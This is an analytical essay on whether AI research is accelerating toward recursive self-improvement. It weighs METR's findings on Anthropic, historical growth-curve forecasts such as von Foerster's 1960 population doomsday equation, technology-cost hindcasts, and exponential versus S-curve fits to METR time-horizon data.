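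Outsiders can't check the main reasons for these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears most directly on the value of r, and readers have to take it on trust. METR's judgment deserves considerable weight because it had access that no other outside group had and was free to say that its conclusions rested on hidden evidence, but it is much weaker support than published figures would be.

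### How much research labour a doubling takes

A twofold speed-up implies a large increase in labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the overall rate. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Models improve because companies use more training compute and researchers find better algorithms. If each used to supply half of the progress, and training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

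Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of the increase in speed, so making progress two to three times faster takes roughly four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff report an increase of about twelve times. The similar figures lend her estimate some support, but Lifland and colleagues warn that such reports may be too optimistic, and Cotra calls her own estimate very uncertain.

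The growing difficulty also means that a single jump in labour speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose software efficiency has been doubling every year, β is 0.8, and AI suddenly adds enough labour to double the growth rate. If labour then goes back to growing at its old pace, after one year efficiency will be growing 1.4 times as fast as before the jump, and after two years 1.2 times as fast. To keep progress at twice the old rate without faster growth in computing power, effective labour has to keep growing at twice its old rate. Hiring can't achieve that for long, so AI would have to become more useful to research every year.

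A measured doubling is therefore compatible with very different values of r. It could be the start of a loop in which better AI produces ever faster progress, or a large, one-off gain from tools that automated the easiest parts of research, and progress would look much the same in the first year either way.

### Earlier automation or a self-sustaining explosion

On 12 November, Davidson distinguished two conclusions that people were drawing from METR's findings: that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, and that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. He regards the findings as strong evidence for the first and moderate evidence for the second.

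This is because fully automated research can arrive early without any explosion. AI turned out to be better at research than Davidson had thought, and to be improving faster, so less further improvement is needed to automate research fully. In one of their methods, Lifland and colleagues extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line, with no further acceleration, and still find that AI will probably be able to replace a company's human researchers by the end of 2027.

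An explosion requires more. Every improvement in AI has to cause a larger one, even if computing power is fixed. Davidson divides this loop into three links and asks what METR's findings imply about each:

| Link in the loop | Davidson's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Better AI supplies more research labour | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More labour increases total research effort | Stronger, but computing power could still become a bottleneck |
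| More research effort produces better AI | Slightly stronger |

The strength of the loop depends on all three factors together. With a ratio of 1.4 for total research effort and a weight of 0.55 for labour, as in Greenblatt's equation, the result is 0.77 (1.4 × 0.55) if doubling AI capability only doubles the labour it supplies. Growth then slows, because the result is below 1. If doubling capability quadruples the labour, the result is 1.54 and growth accelerates. The link between capability and labour, on which Davidson changed his mind most, could therefore decide whether growth accelerates or slows, but nobody has published a reliable measurement of it.

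Davidson argues that labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without being held back by computing power, which counts against the strongest bottleneck views that economists have endorsed. It doesn't count against a bottleneck that appears later, which he has always considered more plausible. In the strong-bottleneck column above, ten times the labour brings 1.8 times the speed, so a doubling of speed would be about the most that labour could ever achieve. Given METR's uncertainty, even that case is not completely ruled out, but a further doubling of speed with the same computing power would rule it out.

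Some of the recent progress may also have come from easier discoveries rather than more labour. Davidson gives the example of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. He reasons that, since progress did become faster, anyone who doubts that AI has increased research labour very much should conclude that research effort produces more progress than people had believed.

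Tadepalli published another explanation on 28 November. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that this would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than 50 percent. In the simplest case, labour and computing power grow by the same factor. Labour then accounts for 55 percent of the gain under Greenblatt's equation, and 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent.

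METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a company can also give its researchers more chips for experiments. Tadepalli infers from Anthropic's incentives that it did so, and Bot Mutiny notes that METR did not verify how the company divides its computing power. If the inference is right, Davidson's argument from elimination fails, because progress could speed up without any link being stronger than expected. The evidence against strong bottlenecks would also be weaker, since labour would not have achieved the doubling alone. The acceleration would still be real, but sustaining it would require ever more chips, which need money and electricity that can't be copied like software.

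Lifland and colleagues are more confident than Davidson that an explosion is near, and they estimate a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Even on its most aggressive settings, their previous model gave a probability below 4 percent to a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026. This error is a good reason to revise the model, but also to be cautious about the dates it now produces. They describe their attempts to explain the error as highly preliminary.

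Davidson thinks the loop "still could go either way", but expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even if the loop never becomes self-sustaining. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reaches a similar position from the philosophical debate. It rates the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could increase AI capabilities by enough, and quickly enough, to matter for safety. That claim does not require r to be above 1, since at three times the usual speed, a year brings three years of progress even if the growth rate falls afterwards.

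## How far past growth curves held when extended

All these estimates assume that a relationship measured in the past will continue. Forecasts whose dates have passed show how well that assumption has worked. One old forecast used a curve that reaches infinity on 13 November 2026.

### The population forecast for 2026

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* that gave this date as the moment when the human population would become infinite. They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a growth law with a returns exponent of almost exactly 2. Its solution is

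N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The data typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent, which is remarkably little for estimates going back to antiquity.

They also gave a reason for the exponent. Crowding slows the growth of most species, as in the logistic equation. But people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might protect its members better and improve their living conditions. The growth rate per person would then rise with the number of people.

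The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday and that the fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* explained that the forecast assumed no nuclear war and an unlimited supply of food.

The table compares the formula with the actual population. The figures up to 1999 come from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001), and the latest comes from TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

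| Year | Formula | Actual population | Yearly growth since previous row, formula | Yearly growth since previous row, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion | | |
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4 billion | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| 1999 | 6.6 billion | 6 billion | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| October 2026 | about 2 trillion | 8.3 billion | 23% | 1.2% |

The forecast did well for more than thirty years, and if anything it was too low. *Papers on World Population* lists a 1987 follow-up in *Science* by Umpleby, titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to lose accuracy around 1993. By 1999 the population had fallen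 behind the forecast, and by October 2026 the formula was more than 200 times too high.

The growth law had failed much earlier. It requires the percentage growth rate to keep rising, but Johansen and Sornette report that the actual rate peaked at 2.1 percent in 1970. The population was then ahead of the curve, and it took two decades of slower growth for the curve to catch up. The forecast therefore still looked successful in 1987, although the growth rate had stopped rising 17 years earlier. The same can happen with a technology trend, so the growth rate is worth checking as well as the level.

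Cohen says von Foerster's curve failed because it didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Food, land and energy had not run out, so a search for physical limits would have missed the cause.

Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster wanted to show this. Rocha, who discussed the 1960 paper with him, describes it as a tongue-in-cheek warning that extrapolating from past data fails for self-regulating systems. The 1960 paper does call for a mechanism to control birth rates. But it also claims to predict doomsday to within about ten years and presents its method as increasingly accurate, saying that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

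Most of the apparent gain in accuracy across that sequence came from the predicted date getting closer. Charlemagne lived about 1,200 years before that date, so his error would have been a quarter of the time remaining, compared with 15 percent for an error of ten years in 1960.

### Longer records and later dates

In 1993 work that Ord summarizes, the economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which again means a returns exponent of 2. The population has doubled since 1974, so if the relationship had held, the growth rate would have doubled too, to about 4 percent a year. Instead it fell, averaging only 1.2 percent a year between 1999 and 2026.

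A growth curve can hold for centuries but over only a few doublings, and that success is weak evidence about the next ten. Von Foerster's data cover two thousand years, in which the population grew only about tenfold, or a little over three doublings. Ord points out that a hyperbolic model of AI might instead hold for a short time but over a very large range of capabilities.

Refitting the curve to newer data also moved the date at which it reaches infinity. Johansen and Sornette used population figures up to 1998. A simple hyperbolic formula, fitted without a preset date, gave 2078. A more elaborate version, with oscillations around the curve, gave 2052, plus or minus ten years. When they fixed the date at 2030, 2040 or 2050, each choice reproduced the acceleration reasonably well. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that even a date around 2100 fits reasonably well if the exponent changes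 slightly.

Forty more years of data had therefore moved the predicted date of infinity by 25 to 50 years, far outside the original margin of five and a half years. That margin assumed the growth law was correct and measured only how precisely the data fixed the date. The main source of error turned out to be the law itself. Singularity forecasts that give a narrow range of dates often have the same weakness.

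Johansen and Sornette interpreted the date as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, not as a forecast of infinite population, and suggested that the change had already begun with the peak in 1970. This reading is more sensible, but it makes the date much less useful for planning. The peak came about 80 years before the date, a gap as long as a human lifetime, though they note that it is only 4 percent of the period they studied.

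*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* fits hyperbolas to world population from 1000 to 2020 and to world output from 700 to 2018. It warns that the infinities in these curves come from treating growth as continuous. For example, the hyperbola with A = 1 at the start and k = 0.1 becomes infinite at time 10. If growth instead happens in steps of one unit of time, A is only 6.1 at time 10 and stays finite at every later date. Growth is still explosive, but the date of the infinity is no longer meaningful.

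### Tests on technology costs

The world population curve is a single case, and it is famous partly because it failed so dramatically. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested growth curves on 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer. They had 10 to 39 years of inflation-adjusted data on cost per unit for each technology. They used a method called hindcasting, in which they fitted a curve to the data up to a past date, forecast the later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

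They tried six formulas, including a general version of Moore's law, in which costs fall exponentially with time, and Wright's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. Its extra parameter had let it fit chance patterns in the old data that did not recur.

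In the pooled results, the square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, rose by about 2.5 percent a year. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to predict that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. With error growing at this rate, the expected error in the solar forecast rose from a factor of two after 11 years to a factor of about five after 21.

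Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out why errors grow in this way. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year's cost is last year's cost, plus the average change, plus a random shock that never goes away. If someone estimates the trend from m yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead, the average squared error is roughly proportional to

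τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made. The second comes from error in the estimated slope, which matters more the further the line extends. The two terms are equal when τ equals m. When the forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back, the second term is larger.

| Years ahead | Relative error with 5 yearly changes | Relative error with 30 yearly changes |
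|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 5.8 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies with 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but they were larger because a good or bad year tends to carry over into the next. Once Farmer and Lafond corrected for this, the model matched the data well. Exponential trends in technology are therefore usefully predictable, since their direction usually persists and the size of the likely error is known in advance.

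The errors are still large for the singularity debate. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically. By their figures, a ten-year forecast for an average technology with ten yearly changes on record has a standard error of about half the predicted progress, measured in doublings. If the trend predicts ten doublings, there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the actual number will be between five and fifteen, which is an improvement of between 32-fold and about 33,000-fold.

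The tests give limited support to longer forecasts. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster without the later data would not have known which ones to drop, although Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results don't depend much on which data they include. There were also signs that progress beyond 11 years was slightly slower than the trend predicted. Their main results stop at 20 years. They report that including longer hindcasts makes very little difference, but few technologies have records long enough for any. Kurzweil's forecast for 2049 extended a curve by 44 years, and only milk, among the 53 remaining technologies, has a record long enough to test a forecast of that length.

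Wright's law ties progress to production instead of time. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), finds that it predicts only slightly better than Moore's law and that the two usually err in the same direction by similar amounts. Nagy and colleagues explain this similarity by noting that production of nearly every technology in their data grew exponentially, which makes the two laws' forecasts almost the same.

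Forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law would differ greatly if production stopped growing. Under Moore's law, costs would keep falling at the same rate. Under Wright's law, they would fall more and more slowly, because each doubling of total production would take longer than the last. Nagy and colleagues say that their data contain few technologies whose annual production fell significantly. The tests therefore provide little evidence about what happens to progress when funding runs short, which is the case that matters most for AI hardware, where spending has been doubling every year.

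### Why early data don't reveal a ceiling

A trend can also bend because it approaches a ceiling. On a logistic curve, the ceiling reduces the per-unit growth rate by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling already reached. At a level of 5, the reduction is 5 percent if the ceiling is 100 and 0.05 percent if it is 10,000. Telling these two ceilings apart at that level requires measuring the growth rate to within a few percent.

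Real data are too noisy to tell the two ceilings apart in advance. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of transistors fell at an average continuous rate of 0.50 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.24 from year to year. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of years, so it would take about 90 years of data to bring the standard error down to 5 percent of the rate. A technology growing at that rate would go from 5 to 10,000 in about 15 years if nothing slowed it down, so it would reach either ceiling long before 90 years of data were available.

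The slowdown becomes visible only as a technology nears its ceiling. Growth is 10 percent slower than at the start when the technology reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and 50 percent slower when it reaches half. Getting from the first point to the second takes just over three of the original doubling times, whether the ceiling is a hundred or a trillion. For a technology that initially doubles every year, that leaves about three years to notice the slowdown, and noise in the data would hide the early part of it.

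Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Predictability* that nobody can calculate with certainty when an epidemic will peak until it has peaked. Forecasts are reliable only for a short period, after which the possible paths diverge extremely fast. Epidemics should be easier to forecast than technological growth, because the number of people who can catch a disease is limited, researchers understand how infection spreads, and new data arrive daily.

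*Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* examines the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, where new infections in the second phase peaked on 24 May. An S-curve fitted to the data up to 25 May put the final number of cases at 223, with a range of 200 to 247. Four days later the estimate was 271, and by 6 June it had settled at 249, just outside the first range. The peak could not be detected until a week after it happened. The outbreak had already levelled off once, in the spring, before escalating again. A ceiling fitted to the first wave would have been too low for the same reason that an S-curve for one technology can be too low for its successor.

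Estimates of the final size of Brazil's 2015 and 2016 Zika outbreaks likewise settled only when the data extended slightly past the turning point, according to *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*. Mosquitoes become scarce there from May each year, so the turning point probably came before then, and fixing its date made the estimates converge. For technology, the equivalent knowledge from outside the curve would be about chip physics or research budgets.

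### Predicting the end too early

Forecasters who don't know where a curve's ceiling is can also easily predict a slowdown that doesn't come. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve), a May 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, collects examples. The International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly forecast that new solar installations would level off or even fall. Installations kept growing instead, and the next forecast showed them levelling off from the new, higher level.

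Such an error compounds, as does the error from extending an exponential too far. If yearly installations double every three years, a forecast that they will stay constant is too low by a factor of two after three years and by a factor of ten after ten. The forecasters were right that growth must end, but they had no evidence that it would end when they predicted.

In Alexander's second example, the United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, but in many countries they kept falling. Von Foerster had missed a slowdown in population growth, and later forecasters underestimated how far that slowdown would go. A third example, an S-curve fitted to AI measurements in early 2026, also failed quickly.

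Alexander chose these cases because the forecasts were wrong, so they can't show how often predicted slowdowns fail to happen. He also gives a case in which growth did stop. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engines, then stalled at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody wanted to pay for the next generation. Kurzweil's series of S-curves doesn't rule out this kind of stall.

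### The rule that trends last as long again

Alexander says the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand the process behind it. For people who don't trust anyone's understanding of AI, he proposes defaulting to Lindy's law, under which a trend will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so it was seven years old when he wrote and, by this rule, should last about seven more. He puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22 percent.

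That figure follows from the assumption that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. If the trend ends within two years, the seven years so far are more than seven ninths of its life, so we are in the last two ninths. The chance that a random moment falls there is 2/9, or 22 percent. In general, a trend of age T lasts at least t more years with probability T/(T + t). The seven more years that Alexander calls an average are the median. The average is infinite under this rule, because a small share of trends would last extremely long.

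The result depends heavily on when the trend began:

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Ends within 2 years | Lasts at least 20 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1890, Kurzweil's first computing data | 136 years | 1% | 87% |
| 2017, Alexander's date for the language model GPT-1 | 9 years | 18% | 31% |
| 2019, Alexander's start of the scaling era | 7 years | 22% | 26% |
| October 2025, Anthropic's faster progress | 1 year | 67% | 5% |

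These are all real trends, but they describe different quantities, and the rule provides no way to choose which one a forecast about AI should use. Alexander himself calls the choice of 2019 somewhat arbitrary and says he doesn't know what the underlying probability distribution (a Pareto distribution) would mean for AI.

Lindy's law also requires complete ignorance about the process, which is rare. In 1960, hyperbolic population growth had lasted 1,960 years in von Foerster's data, so the law gave it a 97 percent chance of lasting another 67. But the formula became infinite within that time, so everyone could tell that the true chance was zero. Exponential trends have no built-in end date, but people who know that the cost of the largest AI supercomputers has been doubling every year know too much about the trend for the law to apply.

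People are also unlikely to look at a trend at a random moment. They tend to write about it when it has become spectacular, which may be late in its life. And Alexander counts any change in a trend's shape as its end, including a speed-up, so the chance that AI progress stalls would be lower than 22 percent.

With these reservations, the rule is a reasonable starting point for short forecasts. It is consistent with Farmer and Lafond's finding that forecasts become much less reliable once they cover a longer period than the past data. It also helps with the dispute over the burden of proof, which Alexander places on people who say that AI will never reach some dangerous level and Thorstad places on those who predict a singularity. Under the rule, a seven-year trend has a 78 percent chance of lasting two more years, so anyone who expects it to break by 2028 should have a specific reason. Its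 chance of lasting until 2046 is only 26 percent, so anyone whose forecast depends on it lasting that long should have evidence beyond the trend.

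## Which curve fits recent measurements of AI progress

Many recent AI forecasts extend the trend in METR's time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. Time horizons have no maximum, so they can be tested for exponential growth, whereas most test scores level off as they approach 100 percent even if AI keeps improving.

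### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, most of them in software. The shortest, such as identifying which file is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Looking up a simple fact takes about a minute, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Professionals with an average of five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, making more than 800 timed attempts that took 2,529 hours in total.

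METR then gave the same tasks to 13 AI models released between 2019 and 2025. Models fail more often on longer tasks, and METR describes this with a logistic curve for each model:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, h was about 50 minutes. The 80 percent horizons were roughly a fifth as long, or about ten minutes for this model. Because the curve is symmetric, its chance of success on a task of about four hours was 20 percent.

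The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and draw a straight line through the points. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending the line, they expected a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

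METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimate of how long they are. When METR tried the method on repairs to its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, so the same AI could have a horizon of one hour or many, depending on whom METR timed. But if every horizon were ten times too long, correcting them would move each milestone 23 months later and leave the doubling time unchanged. Models also did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with a changing environment, but improved on them at a similar rate.

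### An S-curve through the same data

Kwa and colleagues found that the exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. They also fitted an S-curve, which put the inflexion point far in the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's later data on 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The inflexion point of this curve was 6 June 2025, which would mean that the growth of AI capabilities had already begun to slow when the paper was published eight months later.

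The S-curve also fitted the data more closely than METR's exponential. Its mean squared error, the average squared gap between curve and data, was 27, against 340 for the exponential. Since METR's horizons are in minutes, those figures correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

This result reflects a real slowdown. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, seven months later, had one of 173 minutes. At that pace, the horizon doubles about every eight months. It grew by a fairly steady 11 minutes a month, which looks more like a straight line than an exponential.

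However, the gap between 27 and 340 comes largely from measuring errors in minutes. Suppose a curve is 20 percent too low for both the original GPT-4, at 5.4 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The errors are about 1 minute and 35 minutes. Their squares are about 1.2 and 1,200, so the newer model counts about a thousand times as much. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, and the first five years have little effect. On a logarithmic scale, the two errors count equally. That is also the natural scale for this question, because exponential growth means a constant percentage increase.

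The newest measurements are also the least precise in minutes. METR's 95 percent interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes, so a 13-minute difference in typical error is very weak evidence about which curve fits better.

The comparison was also uneven because Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to minimize the squared error in minutes, while METR had fitted its exponential to minimize errors in the logarithms. The exponential then had the larger error when both curves were scored in minutes. The S-curve also has three adjustable numbers and the exponential has two, so the S-curve can more easily follow chance variations in the data. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested every curve in-sample, meaning on the same data they had used to fit it. The hindcasts of technology costs showed that a formula can fit the past very well and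 forecast badly, so only results from models released later could show which curve forecasts better.

Newer measurements soon contradicted this particular S-curve. Its inflexion point, which is halfway to the ceiling, fell between the releases of leading models with horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling was probably around 200 minutes. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, at 289 minutes, but the interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes included 200. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the later Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the lower end, 318 minutes, is well above the estimated ceiling. The Astral Codex Ten essay on forecasts that predicted a slowdown too early includes this failed S-curve.

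### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues had a second model, which gives a reason for expecting a plateau. It treats AI capability as the product of two technologies. One is the base model, which learns from large amounts of text. The other is reasoning, in which developers train the model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024. In symbols,

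h = γ1 × b × (1 + γ2 × r)

where b and r are S-curves over time for the base model and for reasoning, and γ1 and γ2 are constants that set their importance. (This r has nothing to do with the returns exponent.) For a model without reasoning, r is zero and only the base matters.

When two quantities are multiplied, the percentage growth rate of the result is the sum of their growth rates. If the base model improves by 5 percent a month and the multiplier from reasoning rises by 10 percent a month, the total rises by about 15 percent a month. When the base model levels off, growth continues at 10 percent, and when reasoning also levels off, growth stops. A new technology can therefore hide the fact that an old one has stopped improving, much as in Kurzweil's series of S-curves.

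In the fitted model, the base passed its inflexion point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. Doubling Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50-minute time horizon every seven months gives about four hours by July 2026. Since an S-curve can at most double after its inflexion point, the plateau should have been near eight hours. In November 2026, METR measured the best public models at more than three times that length.

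A third S-curve, for whatever came after reasoning, would restore the fit. Ge and colleagues allow for this, saying that new breakthroughs would keep exponential growth going and that only people who know the field can judge how likely they are. But a model that gains another S-curve whenever progress exceeds its plateau can't predict when growth will end. The exponential forecast does, however, assume a continuing supply of such breakthroughs, as the model implies.

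The preprint calls continued exponential growth "a plausible viewpoint" and presents the plateau as an alternative that deserves equal consideration. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning replaced the question in the title with an assertion, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The data were too few and too noisy to exclude a plateau or establish one, so they supported the question much better than the assertion.

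Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, also add up several S-curves, one for each historical wave of enthusiasm for AI. They conclude that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024 and will fade between 2035 and 2040 without a fundamental innovation. Their data are cumulative counts of well-known AI systems and research papers. Researchers could publish fewer papers each year while AI systems improved faster, so slower growth in the counts would not necessarily mean slower growth in capability.

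### Scoring curves on data they have not seen

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoids the weakness of an in-sample fit by hindcasting, as the tests on technology costs did. It repeats the forecasts each time an observation is added to the data and scores them mainly by their error over the following six months.

They applied this to four measures:

- METR's time horizons, as logarithms
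- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- an index of mathematics tests
- an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools

The comparison included eight curves. The slowest-growing was a single straight line. Two others also used straight lines, one with separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and one with a bend at a date estimated from the data. The remaining five curved upwards, ranging from a line with a small logarithmic term, through a quadratic, a power law and an exponential, to a hyperbola. Because the curves were fitted to the logarithm of the time horizons, a straight line means exponential growth in hours, and the "exponential" means a double exponential like the one Kurzweil fitted to computing.

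Three of the measures showed strong evidence that progress had accelerated, rather than following a single line from 2023 onwards. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted all three best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Only the WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for WeirdML's restricted conditions, but also warns that the index covers only about a year before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect.

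The researchers could not settle which accelerating curve is right. To test how secure the best fit was, they dropped one observation at a time, or a tenth of the days in the daily data, and checked whether another curve then fit better. Several accelerating curves performed about as well as the pair of lines on any single measure. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports the same difficulty using a different statistical method. Four reasonable growth models fit METR's revised data equally well but give very different forecasts.

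The pair of lines also relies on hindsight. Epoch AI's test on time horizons begins with the data available in January 2024, eight months before o1-preview, so nobody could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models at that point. The result describes what happened well, but it's weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast the acceleration or can forecast the next one.

None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so the test doesn't directly compare acceleration with the S-curves of Ge and colleagues. Two of the eight could have shown a slowdown, since the second line in each can be flatter than the first. On three of the four measures, the line for reasoning models was steeper. Ge and colleagues and Epoch AI agree that reasoning models gave progress a second boost, but disagree about whether that boost will soon end.

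### From seven months to 3.6

METR's own figures had begun to point to a faster rate before Epoch AI's test. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The doubling times, in days, depended on both the tasks and the period:

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
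| All since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Horizons grew faster in later periods in every column, including the one with the original tasks, so the revision did not cause the acceleration. It did make the acceleration look larger, because the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the line between them steeper. The first row hardly changes because METR kept the old estimates for the models released before 2023.

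*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the revision, predicted that the faster growth would end in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the acceleration to reinforcement learning, which developers could at first expand very quickly because it used little of their computing power. If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent of the computing power that goes into a model, a tenfold increase in it adds only 9 percent to the total. Once it uses half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total computing power, and progress should return to roughly its old rate.

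This is a better argument for a slowdown than the fit of an S-curve because it includes a cause and a date. So far the slowdown has not appeared. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, updated 20 November 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The seven-month doubling trend, continued from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would have reached less than seven hours by then. The prediction in the forum post was for a full return to the old rate by the end of 2027, so it could still come true.

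Models did worse on work that needs judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They did improve at designing tests, from clearly below the bar a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for the newest models. But two grades a year apart aren't enough to estimate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

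Time horizons may also grow more slowly on ordinary work inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at an 80 percent success rate. The horizons that forecasters project from general test scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measures on its own staff's work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If the factor of 33 stayed constant, horizons on real work would trail the projections by about a year and a half at the current pace. But OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October, which matters more for the shape of the curve. If that continues, horizons have a longer doubling time on real work than on METR's tasks, and the gap will keep widening, though four months is a short period for such a conclusion.

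### How far to trust the doubling time

Measuring the newest models has become difficult because they complete most of the available tasks. In the January revision, METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the others. In a March 2026 note, METR described a statistical mistake. Correcting it shortened the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent but had less effect on earlier models.

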